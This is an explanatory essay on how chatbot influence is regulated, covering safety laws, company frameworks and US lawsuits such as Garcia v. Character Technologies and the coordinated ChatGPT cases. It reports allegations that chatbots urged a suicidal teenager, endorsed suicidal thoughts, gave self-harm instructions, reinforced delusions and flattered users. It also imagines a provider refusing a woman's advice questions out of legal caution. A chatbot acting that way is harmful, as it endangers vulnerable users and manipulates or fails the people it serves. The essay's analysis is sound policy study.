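Blocks are aimed at content. Accountability measures mostly target the provider's process, although a right to sue for damages targets results. Locks don't fit any of the five targets well, because they limit who can use a product without changing the product.

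| | California | New York | Australia | OpenAI's measures in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks | None | None | Age checks for high-risk services | Age prediction, with different behaviour for under-18s |
| Blocks | Responses to suicidal users, and no sexually explicit material for minors | Responses to suicidal users | Limits on self-harm material, instructions for violence and sexual material | Limits that also take account of delusions and distress |
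| Relational measures | Reminders that the chatbot isn't human, mainly for minors | Reminders at the start and every three hours | Few | Attention to emotional reliance, less emotive models for users in severe distress, and alerts to parents |
| Accountability | Lawsuits by people harmed, and annual reports on suicide prevention | Legal action against providers | Complaints, annual reports, dedicated safety staff and large fines | Little outside scrutiny |

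Small differences in wording determine which products these laws cover. California exempts chatbots "used only for" purposes such as productivity or technical assistance, so Fraser and colleagues conclude that its law applies to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. New York exempts chatbots "primarily designed and marketed for" such purposes, so it is unclear whether its law covers ChatGPT. Fraser and colleagues favor including ChatGPT because many of the worst reported cases involved general-purpose chatbots.

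Australia's code bases a provider's duties on how likely its system is to generate restricted material, which the provider has to assess. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages and control access. If the risk is medium, it can choose between age checks and measures that make the harmful outputs less likely. The code also requires websites that distribute AI models, such as Hugging Face, to enforce terms that require their customers to follow Australian law. This could help with models that people download and adapt, many of which would not be covered by a rule aimed only at companies that run chatbots.

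Reminders are the most common relational measure. Since August 2, 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Reminders are easy to add and may help people who are confused. But Fraser and colleagues point out that users can know a chatbot isn't human and still become strongly attached to it. The woman in case D has never mistaken the chatbot for a human. She also wouldn't see New York's three-hour reminder if she asked one question and logged off after ten minutes.

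Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 went further. They covered AI services that imitate human personalities and form emotional connections with users. The draft required providers to prompt people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to watch for signs of dependence. It also prohibited them from making it a design goal to replace users' social lives or make users addicted. Because this last requirement concerns the company's goals, an inspector could look for evidence of a violation in its internal targets without first finding a user who had been harmed.

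OpenAI's measures are the most ambitious of the four regimes that Fraser and colleagues compare. They are meant to move a person in trouble away from the chatbot relationship and towards something safer, such as a less emotive model, a parent or the emergency services. OpenAI acknowledges that distress is difficult to detect reliably. Even a system that detected it reliably would not step in for the woman in case D, because she isn't distressed.

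Relational measures can also hurt people who are already attached. Some users reported a sense of loss when OpenAI made its chatbot less emotionally expressive, and much the same happened when the companion app Replika tried to deal with overdependence. Fraser and colleagues recommend introducing restrictions gradually and with proper notice. That seems sensible, but the need for such care also shows why it would be better to prevent dependence than to treat it later.

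### A duty to look after users

The best features of these regimes could be combined. Australia's reporting duties would give outsiders a way to check OpenAI's relational measures, and those measures would fill the largest gap in the Australian code. Fraser and colleagues support this, but think it would not solve the main problem, the provider's power over its users. A companion chatbot company benefits when users become attached, while users, their families and public services bear much of the burden if things go wrong. The company also controls a relationship that its users may find hard to give up.

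This is close to Pettit's complaint about unchecked power. Rules that forbid particular replies or require reminders leave that power unchecked.

Fraser and colleagues propose a general duty of care that would require providers to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm and to act in their users' best interests. Completing a checklist would not be enough to meet the duty. Of the legal rules discussed here, this one would cover case D most clearly. If the company's own data showed that many people were losing the ability to make personal decisions, it would have to respond, even though every reply was sensible.

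Fraser and colleagues expect companies to object that they couldn't tell in advance what the duty required. They cite the UK as an example of where such objections can lead. It originally planned a broad duty of care for online platforms but ended up with fairly specific rules, and a company that follows them is protected from liability. Fraser and colleagues suggest that regulators and companies develop guidance together while the general duty stays in force, but they don't work out how courts would apply that duty.

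Another, less obvious drawback of a duty to act in users' best interests is that the company would be the first to decide what those interests are. A provider worried about breaking the law might refuse to advise the woman on her marriage after her tenth question that month, which would take another decision away from her. A narrower duty to prevent foreseeable harm would carry less of this risk, as would a duty to ask her occasionally whether she still wanted to use the chatbot this way.

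The evidence for such a broad duty is also incomplete. Fraser and colleagues accept that the known deaths don't establish a general causal link between companion chatbots and extreme outcomes, and that nobody yet knows how often true dependence occurs. They still consider the possible harm serious enough to act on. Their argument supports rules that require companies to collect and share data more strongly than it supports rules that assume the results in advance.

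### What AI companies require of themselves

AI companies have two kinds of written rules relevant to influence. Safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities and set out what the company will do if a model acquires them. Other documents describe how models should behave in ordinary conversations.

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, tracked persuasion as one of four dangerous capabilities. The April 2025 version dropped it. The framework now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe and new, and its harm is either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

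These criteria suit a framework designed to prevent catastrophes but exclude most of the harm that critics of AI influence worry about. If chatbots slowly weakened the judgement of 100 million people, who could recover it with practice, the harm would be neither immediate nor impossible to remedy. OpenAI's separate promise to hold back models that are too sycophantic fills part of this gap, but it doesn't cover a model that is very persuasive without being sycophantic.

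Google DeepMind did the opposite in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse its manipulative abilities to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, and severe harm could reasonably be expected to follow. Like the AI Act's rule, the threshold is defined by both a technique and a result. It is also written for cases where someone misuses the model, so it fits a government that runs a propaganda campaign much better than a chatbot that has learned from users' ratings to tell them what they want to hear.

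The documents on model behaviour apply more directly to the woman's situation. The December 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which Fraser and colleagues studied, requires models to respect users' real-world relationships and avoid confirming unfounded beliefs. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. Human agency is one of them, but the foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and a user's instructions are normally the best guide to those intentions.

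In case D, these two values can conflict. The woman asks what to say at dinner, and a faithful chatbot tells her. A chatbot designed to support her agency might first ask what she wants to say. She could reasonably find that question irritating on any one evening. The reason for asking becomes clear only after many evenings, so the chatbot would need some record of the pattern, which would reduce her privacy.

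Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models is more explicit about independent thinking. It says Claude should offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, and encourage people to think for themselves instead of relying on it. Part of the reason is that a model that talks to millions of people could affect a society far more than one person with the same habits.

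The constitution also contains two tests that resemble philosophers' accounts of autonomy and manipulation. The first is that reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, for example, so Claude can write it for them. The second is that if Claude would be uncomfortable telling a person how it was influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

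The second test works well for case C, because a chatbot that left out every reason to leave would have something to hide. The first test is less decisive in case D. The woman might endorse her reliance now and regret it later, or her reliance might have changed the standards she judges it by.

Anthropic also enforces different parts of the constitution in different ways. It absolutely prohibits Claude from helping with weapons capable of mass casualties and from generating child sexual abuse material, among other things, but Claude has to weigh support for independent thinking against other considerations, such as being useful. This difference makes sense, because there is almost never a good reason to produce abuse material and there are many good reasons to give someone a direct answer. But it makes the commitment to independent thinking much harder for outsiders to check. One abuse image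 would show that a model had crossed an absolute limit, but one direct answer to the woman's question wouldn't show a violation, because the constitution allows such answers.

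## Free speech, liability and the limits of regulating influence

In the United States, the outcome of a case can depend on what the claimant complains about, before anyone considers how bad the harm was. Two cases involving Google in 2026 show this. In one, users complained that Google had advertised its Play Store as safe while it was full of fraudulent investment apps. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a federal judge dismissed their claims but let them try again. In the other, a young woman who said she had become addicted to YouTube and Instagram as a child won $6 million from Google and Meta. The users' complaint depended on apps that other people had made, whereas the young woman's lawyers challenged how the companies had built their own services.

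Two laws explain the difference. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 protects online services from liability for content that somebody else provided, and it defeated the claims about the Play Store. The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages awarded in private lawsuits. It has exceptions for fraud, incitement and a few other categories, but not for manipulation in general. A US version of the EU's ban on manipulative techniques would therefore face a constitutional challenge that a law against fraud would not.

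A chatbot generates its own replies, so Section 230 fits it less well than it fits a website that hosts users' videos. The First Amendment is probably the larger obstacle to legal claims about chatbots.

### Suing over the design

Claimants try to avoid both obstacles with an argument about design:

1. Companies must take reasonable care in designing what they offer the public. If it counts as a product, they can be liable for injuries from a defect even if they were careful.
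2. The design of an app includes features such as autoplay, age checks and memory.
3. The company chose these features itself, so Section 230 doesn't protect them. They aren't a message either, so the First Amendment doesn't protect them.
4. One or more of these features injured the claimant.
5. The company is therefore liable, whatever anybody said on the app.

The third step is plausible for autoplay, which starts the next video regardless of its content. It is much weaker for chatbots, because their design affects users largely through words. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls the line between defects in an app and ideas in it illusory, arguing that nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. Goldman also thinks that design choices are part of a developer's expression.

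One way to test a claim is to ask whether the company could fix the alleged defect without changing what the chatbot says. It could add an age check, a limit on daily use or a button for reporting a disturbing conversation. In testimony to the US Senate, Garcia (2025), whose son died after using a chatbot, objected to "memory that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A company could remove that feature without banning any particular sentence, although the chatbot's replies would change.

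Sycophancy fails the test because the only way to fix it is to change what the chatbot says. So does case C, in which a chatbot gives a woman true reasons to stay with her partner and none to leave. If a charity had secretly told the chatbot to omit the reasons to leave, that instruction would be a design choice in the same sense as an editor's instructions to a columnist. Training on users' approval is harder to classify. Nobody at the company chose a message, but a court that ordered the company to stop this training would do so because of the replies it produces.

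### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known test of the argument concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who had been struggling with his mental health and died by suicide in 2024. According to his mother's lawsuit, he became addicted to Character.AI and fell in love with a chatbot based on a character from *Game of Thrones*. CAFE, a legal commentary outlet, reports that in their last exchange he told the chatbot he could come home right away, and it urged him to.

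Megan Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google in October 2024. On May 21, 2025, federal judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage, a judge assumes that the factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid claim, so Conway did not decide whether the chatbot had caused Sewell's death.

Conway held that the app was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems. Garcia had also complained about what the characters said about sex and suicide. In a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". This lets a claimant argue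 that a defect did harm through a conversation. But that reasoning would cover almost anything a chatbot says, since every reply is made possible by some design choice.

Conway also kept Google in the case. Garcia alleged that Google had helped to build the underlying model, and Conway accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Goldman worries that this reasoning could make every company that supplies a model liable for what other developers do with it, and so discourage companies from supplying models.

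Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage". Some reports overstated this as a ruling that the output is not speech. WUFT (2025), carrying an Associated Press report, adds that she let the company rely on its users' right to receive the chatbots' "speech". Recognising that right while leaving open whether the output is speech is odd, but she didn't have to resolve the tension at such an early stage.

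The company's lawyers cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and the game Dungeons & Dragons, according to Courthouse News. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* agrees that a large body of earlier cases supports the company's claim that courts dismiss such suits. The free-speech group FIRE argued that a chatbot's answers result from human editorial choices in training and design. Its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) warned that early decisions about a new medium can become defaults for decades.

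Garcia's lawyers replied that speech needs a speaker who intends to convey something, and that a language model has no intentions. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes this reply and the company's answer that words are "pure speech" and nobody has to prove an intention behind them. The lawyers' argument creates a problem for critics of AI influence, because if a chatbot can't speak because it intends nothing, then on many philosophers' definitions it can't manipulate anyone either.

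An argument based on users' rights avoids the question of intention. A woman who learns from a chatbot that she is entitled to emergency housing has an interest in reading the answer, whoever or whatever wrote it. The argument is awkward in Garcia's case, because the listener was a boy allegedly harmed by the conversations. Even Goldman, who thinks the output is plainly speech, dislikes relying on a listener's rights there.

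No higher court resolved these questions in the case. A filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google, as Clare Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. The court dismissed Garcia's lawsuit and gave both sides 90 days to complete the agreement or ask to reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Conway's order remains an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts can follow or ignore it.

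### The claims against OpenAI

A larger group of lawsuits concerns ChatGPT. Adam Raine's parents brought one of them, *Raine v. OpenAI*, after he died by suicide at 16. In February 2026, a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The order, Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), includes *Raine*. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge so they can share evidence and legal rulings, but it doesn't determine whether any claimant is right.

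The claimants allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and told people how to harm themselves. The allegation about self-harm instructions concerns content that a reviewer could find in a transcript, while the one about delusions concerns influence that may have taken months. A lawyer can include both in one lawsuit by calling the instructions and the influence product defects, but a court may still have to separate them when it considers free speech and causation.

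On October 16, 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents claimants, announced three more lawsuits, which it expects to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide after about three months of philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. His family's lawyers say the chatbot convinced him that life was suffering. The other two claimants, who are both recovering, say that months of manipulation by ChatGPT made them psychotic. No court has yet tested the claimants' accounts.

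OpenAI also faces claims from people who may never have used its product. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, one woman sued OpenAI, claiming that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. OpenAI answered that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A widow who says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack has told the court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Like the classmate in case A, whose forged nude another student made, her husband could be harmed without the system influencing him.

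### The social media trial

The design argument has come closest to a full test in a trial about social media. The claimant, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M., said that she had become addicted as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta and YouTube as defendants. Her lawyers concentrated on features such as autoplay.

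The design argument had already changed in 2023, when the Los Angeles court handling the cases held that social media platforms were not "products" but let negligence claims continue. A later order, *Court's Ruling re Defendants' Motion to Strike* (2024), notes that Section 230 did not bar several of the claimants' theories, though some of their allegations could be read as complaints about other people's content. When Meta raised Section 230 again before K.G.M.'s trial, Judge Kuhl (2026) referred the company to the court's 2023 ruling.

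In March 2026, the jury found that both companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the court had repeatedly told the jury not to consider content, and that Kuhl found substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed K.G.M. regardless of what she saw there. Kuhl reached a similar conclusion about YouTube.

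Meta and YouTube filed notices of appeal in July. Meta says the claimant's theory is an improper attempt to get around Section 230 and the First Amendment, so the appeal could decide whether the theory survives in California. The theory doesn't help every claimant. In November 2026, a California appeals court refused to revive negligence and nuisance claims by four school districts, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*.

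Even if the verdict stands, it will only partly help claimants against chatbot companies. A judge can tell jurors to ignore the videos and consider autoplay, but a judge in *Raine* is unlikely to tell jurors to ignore what ChatGPT wrote. Jurors could still consider the lack of an age check or the company's decision not to end a dangerous conversation, but to assess that decision they would need to know what the conversation was about.

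### Proving what caused the harm

A claimant also has to show that the company's conduct caused the injury. In a California negligence case, the conduct must have been a substantial factor in causing the harm, which means more than a trivial factor but not necessarily the only one. Conduct is generally not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

The harm from a forged nude is fairly simple to identify. Women are suing Elon Musk's AI company over sexual images of them that its chatbot Grok generated, and in September 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. The women may have to argue about whether the company or its users are responsible, but each can point to the image that harmed her, and nobody has to work out what she would have believed or wanted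 without it.

When harm builds up over months in a vulnerable person, the claimant has to do much more:

- identify a feature that contributed, since using the app is not itself a defect
- show that the harm would probably not have happened without that feature
- answer other explanations, such as illness, violence at home or the loss of a friend
- show that the company could have foreseen this kind of harm

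The law firm Hollingsworth LLP says it is demanding to tie an injury to a specific platform feature. In Garcia's case, the company pointed to Sewell's earlier mental health problems and his stepfather's accessible firearm. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* describes a dispute between the two sides, before the next social media trials, over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the claimants' homes. The Habib family's lawyers seem to anticipate this kind of defence, because they stress that Mathias had no history of mental illness and that police found no family or emotional cause.

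A user's vulnerability doesn't by itself defeat a claim. Under a long-standing rule of US injury law, a careless defendant has to pay for the whole injury even if a less vulnerable person would not have been hurt. But the defendant can argue that the user's illness would have taken the same course without the chatbot.

Population statistics may not settle that argument. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 vulnerable teenagers would come to serious harm in a year without a particular chatbot feature, and that the feature raises this to 14. The feature is then responsible for 4 of the 14 cases, or 29%. No family could show from these figures alone that the feature more likely than not caused its child's injury. Yet if ten million such teenagers used the chatbot, the feature would cause 400 extra injuries a year. Lawsuits can therefore miss a large total harm that a regulator could act on.

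Chat logs can strengthen an individual's case, because they record what the chatbot said and often how the user responded. They also help show what the company could have known.

The type of injury can also be an obstacle. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a gambling case in which a federal court dismissed addiction claims because New York product liability law requires a physical injury. The woman in case D, who can no longer make personal decisions without a chatbot, would probably fail in New York for the same reason. She might do better in a state that compensates purely psychological harm, but she would still have to persuade a jury that sensible advice had injured her.

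### A right to freedom of thought

Some lawyers prefer to base their arguments on human rights rather than product defects. Under Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, states may restrict how people express their beliefs in some circumstances, but may not restrict thought itself. Cheong cites a US Supreme Court justice who wrote in 1942 that even the most tyrannical government was powerless to control the inward workings of the mind. Cheong thinks AI systems threaten that assumption because people think out loud to them while their ideas are still forming, and therefore wants courts to apply freedom of thought in practice, alongside free expression and privacy.

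CAFE's commentary answers the First Amendment defence by appealing to the purpose of the right to receive speech. People have that right partly so that they can weigh what they hear and make up their own minds. If a system damages their ability to do so, protecting its output in the name of their rights defeats the purpose. On this view, a teenager who can no longer tell a chatbot from a person has lost some of that ability, which is a different harm from merely hearing a bad argument.

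The argument needs evidence that this loss occurs and that it explains the harm. Voinea and colleagues think users generally treat companion chatbots as make-believe. They quote a woman who compared her chatbot to romance novels, which people read knowing the stories aren't true. If most users see chatbots this way, the analogy with protected novels and games is stronger, though Voinea and colleagues also think companies design these chatbots to blur the boundary between fiction and reality.

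The point at which influence becomes a violation is also hard to define. CAFE gives the example of a Facebook experiment that altered nearly 700,000 users' feeds to change their emotions, which was troubling but not illegal. The First Amendment protects charismatic speakers, including cult leaders, who lead people into false realities, unless they commit fraud or incite crime. If thought deserves absolute protection, a vague definition of a violation is dangerous, because no other interest can outweigh a claimed violation.

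A greater danger is that a government with the power to protect minds could use it to police opinions. In case C, an official would have to decide which reasons for leaving a marriage a fair answer must mention. The requirement might change with the government, from saying more about divorce and children to saying more about violence. An official who disliked opposition to a war could call a persuasive anti-war chatbot a threat to citizens' judgement. CAFE warns that letting courts decide which AI conversations deserve protection would give the authorities an unprecedented censorship tool.

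Governments can also be the source of the influence. Cheong gives the example of ERNIE, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, which reportedly avoided criticising Chinese policies but readily criticised other countries. This is a reason to want some protection against manipulation, and equally a reason not to let the state define what counts as manipulation. Leaving everything to companies doesn't solve the problem, because they are unelected and can also slant the answers they give to millions of people.

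### Three narrower kinds of rule

One reply is to protect only children, whose judgement is still developing and whom the law already treats differently. In August 2026, a federal judge again refused to block a California law that stops social media companies from showing children algorithmic feeds without their parents' consent. According to Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*, the judge told the companies that algorithms which predict what users will find interesting aren't protected speech. That reasoning could support regulating recommender systems, but it may not apply to chatbots, which compose their replies as well as choosing them.

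Rules for children usually require age checks, so adults may have to prove their age too. Goldman argued in 2025 that the First Amendment ruled out mandatory age checks online. The Supreme Court has since upheld a Texas law that requires them for pornographic websites, which weakens the objection, but chatbots carry far more speech that children have a right to read than those websites do. More importantly, rules for children would not protect the women in cases B, C and D, who are adults.

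A second reply is to regulate commercial techniques. US courts give advertising less protection than political or literary speech, and governments may ban misleading advertisements. A rule against frightening customers out of cancelling a subscription would therefore be fairly safe from a free speech challenge, and nobody would have to judge political opinions to enforce it. But it is disputed which speech counts as commercial. Garcia objected to Character.AI characters with labels such as "Psychologist" and "Therapist", which Goldman thought sounded more like gameplay than marketing.

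The third reply is to make companies test their systems and disclose what they find. CAFE suggests requiring companies to study the effects of relationship-simulating chatbots before offering them to minors, and to reveal the psychological techniques they use. Cheong proposes review boards like those that approve university experiments on people, and professional ethics rules for developers. These duties add to public knowledge without forbidding any output.

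It matters a great deal who does the testing. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026) points out that under the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53, companies mostly choose their own testing methods and publish their own results. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's team for ethical machine learning, saw how easily companies can withdraw access they give researchers voluntarily. Facebook suspended the accounts of researchers studying its political advertising in 2021, and Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023.

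Belli's model is food law, which defines "safe" and has public authorities take samples to check. Officials can set a limit for salmonella without taking sides in politics, but to limit how far a chatbot may change people's opinions, they would have to decide which changes are bad.

Lawmakers could instead require long-term tests of whether people can still make decisions without the chatbot, which would not require the government to take a position on marriage, religion or war. Companies might object that having to publish the results is compelled speech, which the First Amendment also limits, but they would have a weaker case against reporting measurements than against endorsing an opinion. The results would also give families evidence about the causes of harm, which they now have to seek through lawsuits.
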